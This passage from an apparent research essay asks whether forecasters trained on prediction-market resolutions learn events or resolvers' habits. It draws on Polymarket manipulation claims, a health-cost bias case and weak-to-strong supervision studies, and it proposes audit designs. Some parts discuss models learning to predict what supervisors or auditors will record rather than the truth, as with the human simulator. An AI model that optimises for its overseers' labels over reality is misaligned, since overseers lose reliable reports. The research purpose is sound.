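Dai and colleagues identified 821 of about 243,000 wallets as likely manipulators because the wallets profited in those periods. These wallets made $8.2 million there and broke even elsewhere. Some of that may be luck, since choosing wallets by their profits also selects lucky traders, who would break even elsewhere too. A rule change provides better evidence. In August 2026 Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, and from August 14 the average covered the last 60 seconds. Pushing the price in the final ten seconds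 then moved the settlement price only a sixth as much, and the unusual trading on Binance largely disappeared.

Unlike in the map case, the recorded answers in the bitcoin case were correct. The alleged manipulators changed the event itself, which was whether the price was above or below its starting point when the contract closed. A forecaster could have learned to expect this without trading. The suspect periods fell disproportionately at night and on weekends, when fewer people trade and a given trade moves the price further. After August, forecasts based on that pattern would have been out of date.

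The owner of the rules can also influence a ruling, and two traders allege that Polymarket did so in the dispute over Strategy's bitcoin sale. The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that William Wood and Thomas Bush filed suit in New York on July 3, 2026. Wood and Bush, who held yes shares, claim that Polymarket in effect imposed a deadline for public confirmation after the fact. They argue in their complaint that a market that won't honor a proven event "does not seek truth; it controls payout."

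The lawsuit's claims include breach of contract and deceptive practices. The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* adds that the plaintiffs want the dollar per share they were denied, further damages and an injunction, and that Polymarket had not responded publicly when the article appeared. Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, describes the allegation more broadly, as a claim that Polymarket's process for finding the truth can be manipulated. These are only the plaintiffs' claims. If they win, Polymarket may have to pay them, but data sets that have already copied the market's resolution will still record that Strategy sold no bitcoin in May.

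## How to tell whether a model predicts events or resolutions

Suppose a trained model gives a corporate sale a 12% chance when the true chance is 30%. It may have learned that the resolver rejects sales disclosed after the deadline, or it may have learned, wrongly, that companies rarely sell. Both lead to the same forecast and earn the same reward, so scores against the recorded resolutions can't distinguish them.

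Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a forecaster trained on market resolutions predicts events or resolutions. But related experiments show that models learn patterns in how people or programs produced their labels.

### Shortcuts in the wording

In *Pitfalls*, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to answer forecasting questions without any news, then tested it on later questions. On four-choice questions that another team had generated from news articles, DeBERTa was right up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When Paleka and colleagues regenerated the questions with a newer model and better instructions, the figure fell to 55%. On yes-or-no questions, where guessing scores 50%, DeBERTa scored 55% on questions from Metaculus and 59% on questions from Manifold, another forecasting site.

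Some of the other team's yes-or-no questions suggest how this is possible. One asked whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. A program had written the question from an article about the discovery, so the answer was yes, even though a sensible forecaster would have said almost certainly not. A model that recognizes such oddly specific questions can answer yes without knowing anything about Detroit.

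The way researchers select questions can also reveal answers. Suppose a data set contains only questions that resolved by January 2024, and one asks whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036. The answer must be yes, because a no could not be recorded until 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published data set and 10% in another had answers that followed from the resolution date.

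DeBERTa would have learned how the questions were made even if every recorded answer were correct. Some of its success may also reflect ordinary knowledge, such as which of four options is implausible. But the result shows that even a small model can find patterns in wording that predict the label without predicting the event.

### Health costs in place of health

A medical case from 2019 is closer to resolver prediction. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial program that American health systems use to find patients who need extra care. They obtained the program's risk scores and the bills, diagnoses and test results for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White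 patients averaged 3.8.

The program's developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for medical need. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers attribute this gap to barriers to care and to differences in how the health system treats Black and White patients.

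The program was therefore well calibrated for costs but badly calibrated for health. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, so checking the scores against the bills would have revealed little error. The program did not take race as an input but reproduced the gap from other information in the insurance claims.

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. They then worked with the manufacturer on a label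 that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with White patients with the same score, by 84%.

The bills were accurate, unlike a false yes, but they measured something other than what the hospital wanted to know. A ruling that follows a question's literal wording can do the same. The program learned to predict what the bills measured, and the researchers could detect this only because they also had health records.

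### Copying a weaker supervisor

The best evidence for language models comes from Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a small model (the supervisor) on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a larger model (the student) on those labels. The student usually became more accurate than its supervisor. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often closed more than half the accuracy gap between the supervisor and a student trained on correct labels. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually closed only about a tenth of the gap.

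Students also copied their supervisor's mistakes, since they agreed with the supervisor more often than it was right. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and its student agrees with it 80% of the time, they must give the same wrong answer to at least 10 of every 100 questions. Larger students copied fewer mistakes. But when the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Using each question only once keeps a model from memorizing individual labels, but the model can still learn its supervisor's recurring mistakes.

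The kind of error mattered as well as the number. In one experiment, the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, so the student could reproduce its answers exactly, and the student ended up barely more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to the predictable supervisor's answers, the student recovered roughly the supervisor's original accuracy, which suggests that it filtered out the random errors and kept the predictable ones.

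In the most extreme version, every prompt included the supervisor's answer. Students then closed 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% when the prompts left the answer out.

Later work suggests that more data does not solve the problem. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites experiments in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) shows that a student can fail to beat its teacher even with unlimited data if a minority group makes up different shares of the two models' training examples. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends the theory to calibration, which the teacher also limits.

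Wrong labels could do more or less harm in forecasting than in these tasks. A large model has often already learned the answer to a science question, so it can rely on something better than the label. It can't have learned next month's events, so it probably depends more on its labels when forecasting. But a single outcome is a noisy signal, so a model needs more examples to learn a habit from forecasting questions.

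### Changing only the resolver

One way to test a forecaster is to ask it the same question twice and change only the resolver. Researchers would write several hundred questions that define an event in plain words, such as whether ordinary drivers can cross the new bridge by June 30. Each question would have two versions. For the bridge, one version would say that a clerk records the answer from the transport department's website, and the other would say that an editor records it from headlines. Both versions would include the same news and ask how likely the event is, so the forecast should not change.

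Because a language model's answers vary, the researchers should average about ten answers to each version. They also need some pairs that change only the clerk's name, to measure how much forecasts move when an irrelevant detail changes. Before running the test, they should write down which questions the two resolvers would probably decide differently and in which direction. Questions about football matches can serve as a comparison, since the resolver should hardly affect their outcome. If the gap between versions has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 400 pairs give a standard error of half a point for the average gap.

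In the bridge example, a model that predicts rulings would give about 40% for the clerk and 70% for the editor. A gap in that direction that is larger than before training would be good evidence that training taught the model to forecast rulings even when asked about events. If the gap was just as large before training, the model probably treats the line about the resolver as part of the question's meaning.

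Finding no gap would prove much less. A model trained on a single resolver may apply that resolver's habits to every question, whatever name appears, and answer 40% both times. Similarly, the hospital program reproduced a racial gap without receiving patients' race.

### Comparing forecasts with audited outcomes

An audit can expose a model that ignores the resolver's name. Researchers would collect questions that resolved after the model's training data ended, and auditors who hadn't seen the forecasts would establish what happened. It then seems natural to check whether the forecasts fit the recorded resolution or the event better in cases where the two disagree.

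On its own, that comparison is misleading. In the corporate-sales example, the resolver misses 60% of sales and never records a false yes, so every disagreement is a sale it missed. A perfect event forecaster would have answered 0.30 each time, for a Brier score of 0.49 against the events and 0.09 against the records. It would appear to be predicting the resolver only because the test selected cases where an unlikely event happened. A model that answered 0.90 to every question would look like a better event forecaster than the perfect one, with a Brier score of 0.01 against the events.

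Researchers can solve this by including cases where the record was right. They should choose a kind of question by features visible in advance, such as corporate sales close to a deadline, and audit every question of that kind or a random sample. They can then compare the model's average forecast with how often the events happened and how often they were recorded as happening. In an audit of 200 questions, those rates would be about 30% (standard error 3 points) and 12% (standard error 2 points). A model whose forecasts averaged 13% would clearly be predicting the recorded resolutions. At 13 minutes per question, the audit would take about 43 hours.

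This would show that the model's forecasts on corporate sales match the rulings better than the events, but not whether the model had learned about the resolver or simply underestimated how often companies sell. An average near 30% would be reassuring, but only for that kind of question.

### A resolver the model has not seen

If a model has learned one resolver's habits, its forecasts should fit another resolver's answers less well. To test this, the researchers would have two resolvers answer the same several thousand questions, and train one copy of the model on each set of answers. They would then give both copies new questions that both resolvers and an auditor had answered. The expected Brier scores for questions like the one about the bridge are as follows (lower is better).

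| Forecaster | Against literal rulings | Against headline rulings | Against audited events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on literal rulings (0.40) | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Trained on headline rulings (0.70) | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Predicts the event (0.50) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If each copy beats the other on its own resolver's answers, that would be evidence that the copies learned to predict their resolvers. The researchers would need several training runs per resolver to rule out chance. A worse score on a new resolver would by itself be weaker evidence, because that resolver might make more random errors, which would worsen almost any forecaster's score.

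Good performance on a new resolver is weak evidence that a model predicts events if the new resolver tends to make the same errors as the old one. Kohli's nine language models provided only about as much information as two independent votes, so replacing one language model with another may not change the resolutions much. Resolutions from an official register or a careful human would be a harder test.

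Chandak and colleagues ran a partial version of this test. They trained their forecaster on questions from five news outlets, including CNN and the *Irish Times*, and tested it on questions from other outlets to check that it wasn't just learning quirks of its training data. The forecaster improved on those questions too. But they wrote and filtered both sets of questions with the same method, so the test could not detect quirks that came from that method.

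### Asking for both probabilities

The researchers can ask the model for two probabilities to distinguish a false belief about companies from a correct belief about the resolver. One prompt would ask for the chance that the company sells by the deadline, regardless of when it discloses the sale. The other would ask for the chance that the named resolver records yes under the rules. The prompts should go in separate conversations so that one answer doesn't influence the other.

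| Chance of a sale | Chance of a yes ruling | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12% | The model has accurate, separate estimates |
| 30% | 30% | It estimates the event well but hasn't learned the resolver's habit |
| 12% | 12% | Training has distorted its estimate of the event, or it treats the two questions as the same |

The researchers should also test the model with the original training prompt. If it answers 12% to that prompt but 30% when asked explicitly about the sale, it can estimate the probability of the event but predicts the ruling by default. Changing the prompt would then be enough to get the forecast a user wants.

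Another check is to ask the model how likely the resolver is to record yes if the sale happens, and how likely if it doesn't. If the model answers 95% and 0%, and gives the sale a 30% chance, it should give a yes ruling a 28.5% chance. An answer of 12% would contradict its other estimates.

A model that has read that resolvers are strict about deadlines could invent a plausible gap between its event forecasts and its ruling forecasts. The researchers therefore need to score the event forecasts against audited outcomes and the ruling forecasts against the recorded rulings.

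Even if a model scores well, its stated probability of an event might be the probability that an auditor would report the event, as with Christiano and colleagues' human simulator. The two probabilities differ only where auditors make mistakes, so an audit can't show which one the model is giving.

### Remedies and their costs

A model that sees the resolver's name during training can learn a separate forecast for each resolver. In the bridge example, it could forecast 40% for the clerk and 70% for the editor instead of 55% for both. That improves its forecasts of rulings but doesn't produce a forecast of the event, because no name in the data represents what happened. A project could fix this by giving audited questions their own label and using that label to request event forecasts. The drawback is that including names makes resolvers' habits easier to learn, while few training examples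 have the audited label.

A model could instead give two forecasts per question, one for the event and one for the ruling. The records can train the ruling forecast, but only audited outcomes can directly train the event forecast. Auditing 5% of 10,000 questions would take about 108 hours and provide 500 outcomes, and Levy's small model learned nothing useful from roughly that many. The event forecast would therefore depend heavily on what the model learned from the other 9,500 questions, including the errors in their records.

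Changing the label worked in the hospital case because good health data already existed for every patient, but it made the model worse at predicting spending. The 3% of patients ranked highest by the model trained on costs accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for the model trained on chronic conditions. A forecaster trained on events would likewise be worse at predicting what a contract will pay.

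Mixing resolvers with different habits can cancel some errors. Assigning them to questions at random prevents the model from guessing the resolver from the topic. But the errors cancel only when the resolvers err in opposite directions, as the clerk and the editor do. Two literal resolvers would still give 40%. Hiring several resolvers also costs more, and their average may be a worse forecast of any one resolver's ruling.

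Accuracy alone is also a poor basis for choosing which resolvers to mix. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove for simple linear models that a student inherits only the supervisor errors it can represent. One of their examples compares two cases in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. They cite *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which examined 12 pairs of language models on 15 tasks, as evidence that a student's gain depends on how well its knowledge complements the supervisor's. A resolver whose mistakes depend on a question's wording may therefore do more harm than one that makes as many mistakes at random.

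Clearer criteria reduce the number of rulings that depend on taste, such as whether a jacket is a suit. They work best when the named source causes the event. For example, one of Chandak and colleagues' questions, about who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister, relies on the parliament's official announcement. Since the parliament makes the appointment, its announcement can hardly differ from the event. A transport department's website only reports that a bridge is open, so a precise rule that relies on it can make rulings more consistent without making them more accurate. Very precise rules can also narrow a question until people no longer care about the answer. And if Wen and colleagues are right that disputes mostly arise from later events, better wording will prevent only some of them.

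Excluding or annulling disputed questions removes many doubtful labels but also changes which outcomes the model sees. Suppose peace talks have a 10% chance of producing a clear agreement, a 20% chance of an ambiguous one and a 70% chance of none. If half the ambiguous agreements amount to real peace deals, the true chance of a deal is 20%. But if traders dispute the ambiguous agreements and the project drops those questions, only 10 of every 80 remaining questions resolve yes, so the model learns to forecast 12.5%. Nobody can correct for this when forecasting, because they don't yet know whether the agreement will be ambiguous.

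Excluding questions can also remove the ones a model would learn most from. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that, in mathematics, simply filtering out wrong labels could lower the quality of the remaining questions and leave the student model weak on hard problems. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a more selective filter, which uses a teacher model's internal activity to predict which of its labels are correct. Token holders and platform staff provide no such data, and someone would still have to check the filter's predictions.

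A better approach is to audit disputed questions and exclude only those with no determinate answer. The model can also forecast annulment as a separate outcome, so that it still learns from annulled questions. This takes more work, and auditors will sometimes disagree about which questions have an answer.

### Two worlds with the same records

All of these remedies need some independent evidence of what happened. If companies sell 30% of the time and the resolver misses 60% of the sales, the questions, earlier news and records could be identical to those in a world where companies sell 12% of the time and the resolver makes no mistakes. A training program that uses only this information would produce the same model in both worlds, and the model's forecast of a sale would be off by at least 9 percentage points in one of them.

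Adding the resolver's name doesn't help, because the name is the same in both worlds. A second output that predicts the event would have no outcomes to train on. More resolvers help only if some of them detect the missing sales, and someone still has to know which resolvers to believe. Clearer rules reduce errors in future questions but don't show which past rulings were wrong. Excluding disputed resolutions doesn't help when everyone agrees that the rules required the resolver to ignore certain sales.

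Li and Cai prove a similar result for linear students and squared error. In their example, two truths are consistent with everything the student can observe. Training on one supervisor's answers makes the student's squared error 1 higher than the supervisor's under one truth and 3 lower under the other. Without correct labels, any method for deciding whether this training helps will be wrong at least half the time under one of these truths. Comparing supervisors doesn't help, because it can't reveal the errors they share.

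The evidence also has to come from a different source than the ruling. In the hospital case, blood tests and diagnoses revealed a problem that a second copy of the bills would not have. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* later used the same case, with a sample of 1,024 patients, to test a method for choosing the least biased label. The method could make that choice because the data included chronic conditions as well as costs.

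Some decisions may require only a modest amount of independent evidence. Li and Cai show that choosing how to weight several supervisors requires estimating fewer unknown quantities than there are supervisors, however complex the student is. Their proof doesn't cover language models trained by reinforcement learning. If something similar holds for those models, an audit could show which of three resolvers to trust long before it provided enough outcomes to train a forecaster.
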